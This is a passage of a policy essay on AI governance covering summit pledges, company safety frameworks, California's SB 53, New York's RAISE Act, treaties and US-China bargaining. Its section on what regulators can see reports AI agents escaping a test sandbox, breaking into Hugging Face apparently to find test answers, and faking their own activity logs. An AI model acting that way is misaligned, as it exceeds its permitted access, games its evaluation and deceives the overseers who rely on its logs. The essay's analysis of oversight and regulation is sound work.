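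The study also gives a rough measure of the trouble vague wording causes. Two of the researchers answered every question separately and at first agreed on only 363 of 480 answers, or 76%. Coin tosses would match about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments.

They also found that the first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. They suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of the gap between the groups would have existed without any commitments.

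The companies' pledge in Seoul is a better test of effect because it had a deadline. Sixteen companies signed it at the summit and four more joined later. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

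Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by the non-profit evaluator METR. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as failing to honour the commitment by November 2025. Two of those eight, IBM and Samsung, had published related material that fell short of a full framework.

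Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't be the reason those exist. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit, which is fairly good evidence that the deadline affected at least the timing. This is stronger evidence of an effect than the G7 and G20 scores.

A company can publish a framework and still commit to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The criteria go well beyond the Seoul pledge, so these scores don't measure how much of it the companies kept.

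One result bears directly on the Seoul pledge, in which the companies accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold had been breached. Yet all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most also avoided committing to major steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether the companies follow their own frameworks.

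Companies have so far faced few consequences for breaking such promises. Around the Bletchley summit, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute pre-release access. No penalty followed, and a month later governments welcomed the leading developers' signatures on the Seoul pledge. The British government said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

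### Institutions and shared terms

The summits also produced institutions, which a tally of kept and broken promises leaves out. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, the British government listed two from Bletchley: the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, and a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Britain had announced its institute a few days before governments endorsed the declaration, so the text cannot have caused it, though hosting the summit may well have. The link between text and result is clearer for the network that joins such institutes. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU put in writing a "shared ambition" to develop one, and it first met six months later in San Francisco, without a treaty. The American member, since renamed CAISI, now measures how far Chinese models trail American ones.

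Bengio's report has also continued. An interim version came out for Seoul and the final one before Paris, as the ministers had hoped. A later edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), cites both the White House study and the scoring of the companies' frameworks. Governments that disagree about policy at least share a summary of the evidence, including evidence on how well voluntary promises work.

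These institutes depend on whoever funds them. Leicht points out that the US government came close to closing its own, and nothing in the Seoul texts would have prevented it.

Non-binding declarations are quick to agree and easy to join. GovAI described the summits as the only AI forum to have involved both the United States and China from the start. A treaty would have been much harder for either to accept. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that the United States sees no reason to restrain its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. A declaration does not require either concession.

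Declarations also spread vocabulary. The Bletchley text describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Six months later, the companies in Seoul used almost the same words to define the models their new pledge covered.

Non-binding texts are also easy to revise. The Seoul companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had used revisions to weaken their commitments without clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment if the company doesn't publish what it changed and why.

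Wilkinson and colleagues argue that better summits will not resolve the conflict of interests between the main players, and that non-binding codes may merely document it. They expect rapid progress only after an AI crisis, when the harm from doing nothing becomes too great. But they conclude from past crises, such as the financial crash of 2007–08, that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions and expertise. By that reasoning, the safety institutes and the scientific report could prove valuable even if governments keep few of their summit promises.

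### From pledge to law

The White House commitments were a stopgap that the companies intended to follow until regulation on the same issues came into force. Soft law can also supply the content of regulation, as the OECD's definition of AI did for the EU.

A few companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and the Seoul pledge made this an international expectation. Two jurisdictions have since given the frameworks legal weight, as Stelling and colleagues describe. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it.

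It is unclear how much the Seoul summit contributed to laws requiring AI companies to publish safety frameworks. Even without the summit, legislators could have copied the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI already had. The summit probably helped by getting companies such as Meta and Microsoft to publish frameworks before any law required it, which made it harder for the industry to argue that doing so was impractical.

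Companies owe these legal duties to the authorities in Brussels or California. The Seoul pledge created no duties between states, so China breaks no promise to the United States when a Chinese company that signed it publishes nothing.

SB 53 also leaves companies to write the frameworks the state will judge them by. A court can much more easily enforce a promise to stop training at a measurable threshold than a statement that the developer "may consider" stopping. Until it is clearer what counts as a violation, the law may reward companies for keeping their promises vague.

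## Whether national AI rules really are easier

The EU and California have turned part of the Seoul pledge into law, but no treaty has. This fits the common view that a government can regulate AI at home more easily than it can reach an agreement abroad, though the advantage may be large at one stage of regulation and slight at another. A government must adopt a rule, apply it to companies that object, find out whether they obey, punish those that don't, and revise the rule as the technology changes.

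The table compares California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, with the Council of Europe's AI treaty. SB 53 is a state law, but Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so the American rules for frontier developers come from the states.

| Stage | California's SB 53 | Council of Europe's AI treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding | Majorities in two chambers and the governor's signature | Five ratifications, at least three from Council members |
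| Binding the unwilling | Covers every developer that meets its definitions | Covers only those that ratify |
| Observing | Companies report to the state, which can also demand evidence | States report on themselves |
| Punishing | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No fines, and no court with automatic jurisdiction |
| Amending | Another majority vote | Acceptance by every party |

### How long it takes to decide

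SB 53 moved quickly once its main provisions were in place. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the new duties on 9 July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The state senate approved the final text on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, 82 days after the announcement. The eight senators who voted against the bill could not exempt their districts from it, whereas governments that oppose a treaty can decline to join.

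California's legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that Governor Newsom then had 30 days to sign or veto them, and any bill he ignored would have become law without his signature. A treaty, by contrast, doesn't bind a government that ignores it, and inaction of this kind has so far kept the Council of Europe's treaty out of force.

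China was about as quick. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on generative AI services in April 2023. Seven government bodies jointly issued the final version, without a legislative vote, and it took effect on 15 August. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms.

However, the 82 days cover only the attempt that succeeded. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, neither of which is in SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress wrote to him that the risks were "hypothetical", as Mission Local recounts.

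The EU took longer still. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. The Council of Europe's negotiators wrote their treaty in about two years, so a treaty can be quicker to write than a law. The worst delay comes afterwards, when each state decides whether to ratify the treaty.

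The US Congress had passed none of the three main proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) from the news outlet Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the president vetoed such a bill, Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override him. A treaty that the president supports needs two thirds of the Senate alone, so a treaty faces a lower domestic barrier for some rules and under some presidents.

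### Binding companies that object

OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but the law still applies to it. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must comply with the safety framework they publish, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

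A domestic law can also reach foreign companies. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars a large frontier developer, wherever it is based, from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York without filing a statement of who owns it and whom to contact. But a foreign developer can avoid the law by staying out of New York, and one that trains with less compute than the threshold, as DeepSeek did for R1, is exempt even if it operates there.

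Companies have to obey a law, but they can influence what it requires. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) reports that legislators made concessions to the bill's opponents by dropping the audits, raising the revenue threshold and removing the attorney general's power to update the rules.

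New York's law lost some of the same features. An amendment removed the original bill's requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but said it lacked "adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote the law to resemble California's.

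According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law required little change from them at first, much as the Council of Europe's treaty required little of the EU. In both cases, those who would have to change the most helped decide how much change to require, so a national law can be as shallow as a treaty. But a legislature can pass a law without the developers' consent, which limits the concessions they can demand.

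### What regulators can see

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models exploited an unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. METR found that about 700 AI agents took part and that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.

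SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An official from that office told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Most parts of the definition require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the faked logs might have qualified. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which would have been harder to establish.

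New York will require reports within 72 hours, but its law copies California's definition almost word for word, so the shorter deadline would probably not have produced a report on Hugging Face either.

California deliberately relies on companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) explains that the state lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The checking is still weak, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

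Employees could also provide information, but the law's special whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow wording to late amendments.

Much of what the public knows about the break-in came from OpenAI and the outside researchers it gave access to. The researchers could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI said it had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

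However, a state doesn't have to accept such terms. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's did the same in late September as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena is a legal order to supply evidence, and a court can enforce it. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records without a subpoena and got little.

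Regulators may also get more independent evidence. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and in 2026 California set up a system for recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems.

### Fines that a company could afford

Only California's attorney general can sue to collect SB 53's fines, and only from large developers. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's, and $3 million for each later one. The original New York bill set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. A developer that fails to file its New York statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

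Suppose a company would have to hold back a model for a month to comply with its own framework, and would lose $50 million in revenue by doing so. If it broke the framework instead, it would pay at most $1 million for the violation, even if California were certain to catch it, and would come out at least $49 million ahead. The attorney general would have to prove more than 50 separate violations to make compliance cheaper.

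The AI Act lets the EU fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million. Even if the EU caught only half of violations, the expected fine at that maximum would be $150 million, which exceeds the $50 million gain from breaking the rules.

California's fines are therefore too small to deter a rich company by themselves. It would comply mainly to protect its reputation or to avoid something worse, such as private lawsuits or a stricter law. Countries keep treaties for similar reasons. But California could raise its maximum fine by passing another bill, whereas countries that wanted to fine each other would first have to agree on a court and accept its authority.

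There has been little enforcement of the Western laws so far. No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, and the European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August. China has been more active. Its Cyberspace Administration reported in June 2025 that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. These were mostly apps and online services, so the figure shows how closely China polices what the public uses but is little evidence of its control over frontier training.

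### Rules that are easy to change

The break-in at Hugging Face quickly changed the politics in California. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 strengthened. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). By early December, the attorney general and a state senator had introduced a bill to slow AI development with what CBS News called "speed limits" (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). The order and the bill do not yet bind companies, but neither needs a foreign government's approval.

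Laws differ in how much officials can update them without a new vote. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's main definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. New York's new AI office, which developers will pay for, can write regulations and consider extra reporting duties. The office could perhaps close the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed. The European Commission can itself adjust the compute threshold, currently 10²⁵ operations, at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

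Governments can remove rules just as easily. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI in January 2025. That year, Congress also considered barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The plan failed in July, and California's attorney general and 23 others objected to a similar effort by the Federal Communications Commission, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). In December, Trump issued an order that sought to override state AI laws.

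The hierarchy that makes domestic rules enforceable also allows a higher authority to cancel them. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a single federal law can cancel the state's rules. No authority could do that to a treaty between countries.

### The argument from foreign rivals

Another objection is that national and international rules can't be separated. In the earlier model of racing and restraint, a country that restrains itself alone gets the worst payoff. Legislators who vote for a strict national rule may be choosing that outcome for their country, so they may need an agreement with its rivals first. On this view, governments find it easy to regulate AI at home only when the rules don't make their country fall behind its rivals.

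American policy partly supports this. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) describes how Trump withdrew a draft order on frontier AI in 2026, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership. A weaker order in June let developers voluntarily share models with federal evaluators, but explicitly ruled out using it to justify mandatory licensing. Koonin, a former US energy official now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, calls slowing Western developers without equally slowing others "strategic abdication."

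The strength of this argument depends on how much a rule slows AI development. Publishing a framework or reporting a break-in hardly delays a model, so it gives a rival almost no advantage. A long mandatory pause could shrink a country's lead, but if its rivals learn by copying, it would lose less than the usual estimates of the gap suggest. Fear of China therefore better explains why Congress has not capped training than why it has not required incident reports.

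The argument also tends to assume that the rival is unregulated. Chinese companies have to assess the security of many public AI services, and no comparable federal duty applies in the United States. But China's 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The rules can therefore make releasing a model more expensive while doing little to slow the race to train better ones.

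Politicians at any level of government can argue that AI should be regulated at a higher one. Representative Ro Khanna of California, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level". Federal officials, in turn, point to China. Both may be right that a wider rule would work better, but a country that waits for one has to wait for a treaty.

National rules can also help bring about an international agreement. A treaty on frontier AI would need agencies that know who the developers are and laws that require companies to report. California and New York are building some of this before any treaty requires it.

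### Regulating use and regulating development

Koonin accepts that governments can regulate how people in their own countries use AI, for example in hiring, lending or medicine. He argues that controlling the development of more capable models is a different problem, because that development happens in many countries. He says restraining development is hard because outsiders can't easily verify restraint, states have strong reasons to cheat, and AI's benefits create too many opponents.

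Koonin tests the idea against a proposal to supervise AI companies as examiners supervise banks. A bank can't easily escape its supervisors, because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. He thinks an AI developer could relocate, spread its work across countries or publish its models openly. Even so, he supports requiring developers in the United States to keep records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show those records to a government body.

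SB 53 doesn't fit neatly on either side of Koonin's line. It applies because of how a company trained its model, and it requires the company to assess catastrophic risks from using the model internally. It therefore regulates development, and it is already in force. Koonin's own proposal would also move toward regulating development. He seems to be distinguishing between making domestic developers answerable to the public and limiting what anyone in the world can build.

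The Hugging Face break-in makes the first of these look more valuable than he suggests. An American company's models caused the harm during an internal test, before release. A rule on use would have applied too late, but better containment at that one company might have prevented the harm, whatever developers elsewhere were doing.

Koonin also overstates how easily a frontier developer could evade national rules. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" to build capable AI. Training a model at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 8,000 advanced chips for a year, if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million. The government of the country with the data centre could find out about a customer that size by asking the cloud company. A developer that moved abroad would still need chips, and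 would still have to file in New York to operate there.

His argument is stronger for models behind the frontier. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to reach today's dangerous abilities with much less compute, and legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too. He is also right that no American supervisor can govern a Chinese company that does no business in the United States. A national rule can reduce the danger from developers within its reach, but governments would still need each other's agreement to limit training worldwide.

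### What depends on political will

National policy would keep some advantages even if the current government disliked regulation. A majority can bind a minority, an official can compel a company to produce documents, and a court can make it pay. These powers come from a state's authority over its territory, so a government can leave them unused for years and still have them when it changes its mind, as Alabama and California did within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in.

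States can create similar powers between themselves only by giving up some independence, as the EU's members have done. Fifteen of the 27 governments can adopt a law such as the AI Act over the objections of the rest if they represent at least 65% of the EU's people and the European Parliament agrees. The EU's Court of Justice can fine a member that doesn't obey a judgment. In this sense, the AI Act is an international rule with most of the advantages of a national one. Member governments accepted the EU's authority over decades, mainly to increase trade, and the United States and China have no similar shared authority.

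The speed and strictness of national rules depend much more on political will. Newsom could have signed SB 1047, New York could have kept its larger fines, and Congress could pass any of the bills before it. Without that will, a government with all the legal power it needs may do no more about frontier AI than a summit declaration does.

Political will alone is not enough when AI incidents cross borders. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, according to a Reuters report that Mission Local cites, and SB 53 did not cover that case either. California can widen the law's definition by majority vote. Germany, through the EU, can demand reports from OpenAI because the company sells its products there. But no German law can make the US government share what its agencies learn, or require anything of a developer that does no business in Europe.

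## Agreeing on terms

If Germany wanted US agencies to share what they learn about AI incidents, the two governments would first have to agree on what each would share, how quickly, and what Germany would offer in return. They could negotiate for years before either committed to anything.

A bargaining problem is a disagreement over which of several deals to adopt when every side would prefer any of them to no deal. The set of such deals is the bargaining range. An enforcement problem arises when the sides have chosen a deal but each could gain by breaking it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Either problem can occur without the other, so governments that trust each other completely can still fail to agree on terms.

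Legislators argue about terms too, but a vote ends the argument. The eight California senators who voted against SB 53 could not delay it by waiting for a better offer. A government that dislikes a draft treaty can wait as long as it likes. It can also bluff about the worst terms it would accept, because the other side doesn't know what they are.

### The reward for holding out

Fearon built a model with two phases to study how these problems interact. In the first phase, two states choose between two deals, each favouring a different state. Each state waits for the other to give in, and both are worse off until they agree. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. When one state gives in, the second phase begins, and the states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose. If either catches the other cheating, both stop cooperating for good.

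A state that cares more about later years is more likely to keep an agreement, because it has more to lose by cheating. But it may also take longer to negotiate one, because better terms are worth more to a state that expects to benefit from them for longer, and a year of delay matters less to it.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose an agreement would give two states a gain of 10 a year to share until a fixed end date, *N* years away. One state can accept 4 a year now, or hold out for a year, during which neither gets anything, and then get 6 a year. Accepting yields 4*N* in total and holding out yields 6(*N* − 1), so the state gains more by holding out when *N* is more than 3.

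| Years until the end date | Accept 4 a year now | Hold out one year, then get 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 40 | 54 |

The table assumes that the other state gives in after a year. If there is only an even chance of that, and the first state would otherwise settle for 4 a year, holding out is worthwhile only when more than five years remain. The other state can make the same calculation, so both may hold out. If they do so for four of the ten years, the eventual winner gets 36, less than the 40 it could have had by giving in on the first day.

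In Fearon's own version there is no end date, and neither state knows when the other will give in. If they don't settle immediately, the average wait in years is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

Here the agreement is worth 1 a year in total. One state's share is *x* under the deal it prefers and *y* under the deal it likes less. The two states lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ respectively for each year without agreement. They discount the future at rate *r*, so a low *r* means a long shadow of the future.

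In an example Fearon gives, the winner takes the whole gain, each state loses 5 a year without an agreement, and both discount the future by 10% a year. The average wait is then one year, and the states settle within the first year about 63% of the time. At a discount rate of 2%, the same formula gives an average wait of five years and only an 18% chance of settling in the first year. If the discount rate stayed at 10% but each state lost 10 a year without an agreement, the average wait would fall to six months.

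The terms also affect whether the deal will last. Suppose a state could gain 2 a year by cheating until the other side caught it and responded, each state would lose 0.5 a year without a deal, and *r* is 10%. Fearon's condition for a self-enforcing agreement, one that each side prefers to keep without any outside authority, then implies that a state getting half the gain from the deal will keep it if the other side would respond to cheating within about five years. A state getting only a tenth will cheat unless the response would come within about two years and nine months. A negotiator who wins very lopsided terms may therefore end up with a deal that the other side won't keep.

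Trade talks offer some support for the model. In the Kennedy Round, governments made their key concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's negotiating authority ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies. Fearon thinks they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

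Fearon himself points out most of the model's weaknesses. It allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually settle on something in between. Results vary among models with more options. In some, the sides agree at once, and in others, one side delays for a long time to prove that it can do without a deal. Case studies also tend to cover talks that took place and miss cases in which governments never negotiated seriously because they expected cheating. They therefore probably make bargaining look like a bigger obstacle, relative to enforcement, than it is.

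A known end date, as in the illustration, would also bring back the last-round problem, in which each side expects the other to defect at the end and so has less reason to cooperate earlier. Fearon gives this little weight because it happens only if both sides know the exact date. Nobody knows when AI might give one country a decisive advantage. A leader who thinks it will happen soon has less reason to hold out for better terms, but also less reason to keep the deal once it is made.

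### When one side is gaining on the other

So far the two states' strength has stayed the same. Suppose instead that a leader and a follower in AI can share a gain of 10 a year, or race. Racing wastes 2 a year, and the winner takes the other 8 every year from then on. The leader has a 75% chance of winning, so racing is worth an average of 6 a year to the leader and 2 to the follower. Both would rather agree to a split that gives the leader 7 and the follower 3.

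Now suppose the odds will reverse next year. The follower could then expect 6 a year from racing, so it would no longer accept 3, whatever it had promised. It could demand a new deal that left the leader with 2, the amount the leader could then expect from a race. Even if the follower offered the leader the entire 10 this year, the leader would get 14 over three years, compared with 18 from racing now. Over a single year, the leader would do better with the deal, getting 10 instead of 6. The longer the two sides expect to deal with each other, the stronger the leader's reason to race immediately, even though racing wastes a fifth of the gain.

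Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. The follower would gladly promise not to reopen the deal, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger.

Tingley (2011) developed a model of this kind in *The Dark Side of the Future* and tested it in the laboratory. People divided a resource over repeated rounds for real rewards while their bargaining strength changed, and Tingley varied the chance of further rounds. When further rounds were more likely, the players wasted more of what they could have shared, whereas most earlier work had found that repetition helps people cooperate. The players were volunteers rather than governments, but the experiment is good evidence that the effect occurs when real people bargain.

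Commitment problems also explain why a state might turn down a profitable deal because its rival would profit more. Scholars of international relations call this the relative-gains problem. Fearon argues that it can block a deal only if the states cannot credibly promise not to use a future advantage against each other and cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative power. He found little sign of the problem in trade disputes between the United States and Europe, where officials bargained hard out of worry for their own industries rather than fear of coercion.

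Advanced AI meets Fearon's conditions better than farm subsidies do. A country that got far enough ahead might be able to disarm or outproduce its rival, and tit-for-tat doesn't work once the rival can no longer retaliate. Fearon makes a similar point about civil wars, in which a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal can eliminate its opponents. It is uncertain whether AI will give anyone that much power, but leaders' belief that it might is enough to make agreement harder.

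### What the United States and China would want from a limit

Suppose the American and Chinese governments both decided to limit compute because training runs had become too dangerous. They could freeze each country's largest run at its current size or set a common cap. A freeze at the levels of xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1 would have let xAI keep using about 125 times as much compute as DeepSeek. A common cap of 10²⁶ operations would have forced xAI to cut its run by four fifths and let DeepSeek increase its own 25-fold. Either limit might reduce the danger, but the United States would clearly prefer the freeze and China the cap.

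The two countries' public positions fit this. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing has objected to safety measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026 but also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". So some Americans who want restraint also want terms that preserve the American lead.

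Governments also disagree about how dangerous racing is, and this affects how they bargain. In Fearon's model, the state that loses less without a deal holds out longer and is more likely to get its way. A government worried about AI therefore has a reason to hide its worry. Trump wrote in September that his own leadership and power to regulate were enough protection against AI's dangers, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. He may well believe this, but a president who was privately alarmed and wanted better terms might say the same.

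A state will also delay an agreement if it expects its bargaining position to improve. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and that further American restrictions would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Many Americans expect the restrictions on advanced chips to keep China behind. At least one side must be wrong, but each has a reason to put off concessions as long as it remains confident.

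This has a precedent in the Cold War. In June 1955, the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort" to match American arms production, and that the United States should not give up that advantage for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that American officials in those years preferred an arms race to any deal they could get. Fearon reads the same evidence as showing that Dulles found the race costly but expected the Soviet Union to give in first.

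It is hard to say whether Evangelista's description or Fearon's fits the United States today. If Evangelista's does, there is currently no bargaining range on frontier AI, and better diplomacy won't help. Under Fearon's, both countries would prefer some deals to racing, but they are wasting time and taking risks while each waits for the other.

Negotiators can sometimes widen the range of acceptable terms by linking issues. For example, the United States could offer to relax its chip restrictions in return for a limit on training. But the chips would also help China catch up, so this trade would make the commitment problem worse. A concession unrelated to AI, such as lower tariffs, would avoid this.

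### Bargaining at home

Leaders also have to bargain with their own side. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. At one table, a leader negotiates with foreign governments. At the other, the leader negotiates with the domestic legislators, agencies and interest groups whose support the leader needs. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the deals that would get enough domestic support in a country. Two countries can ratify a deal only if it is in both their win-sets.

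The US Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties makes the American win-set, the range of deals the US could ratify, smaller than a simple majority rule would. If all 100 senators were lined up from the most to the least keen on limiting AI, a president would have to satisfy the 51st to win a simple majority, but the 67th to ratify a treaty. Suppose the 51st would accept a training cap of 10²⁶ operations and the 67th would accept nothing below 10²⁷. The president then couldn't get a treaty with a 10²⁶ cap ratified, even though most senators would vote for it.

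A small win-set can help a negotiator. A president who can truthfully say that the Senate won't accept more may win concessions from the other side. China's leaders can make this argument less easily, since nobody expects their legislature to reject a treaty they want. The tactic is risky, though, because if the Senate demands too much, there may be no deal that both countries can accept.

By 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years negotiating over a ban on all nuclear tests. American senators insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which the Soviet government rejected. The two sides settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests and so needed no inspectors. President Kennedy regarded it as less than he wanted but better than no treaty.

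A president can avoid a Senate vote by making a political agreement instead of a treaty. Everything the United States and China are known to have agreed about AI in 2026 took this form.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The governments did not formally set up the dialogue then.

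On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work. Twelve days earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. China called the accusation groundless.

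Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own list of results. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The two countries would hold the next exchange in November and set up a "communication channel for AI incidents".

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House using almost the same words. But the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list does not mention this agreement and refers to "AI" throughout.

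In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side committed to slowing AI development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

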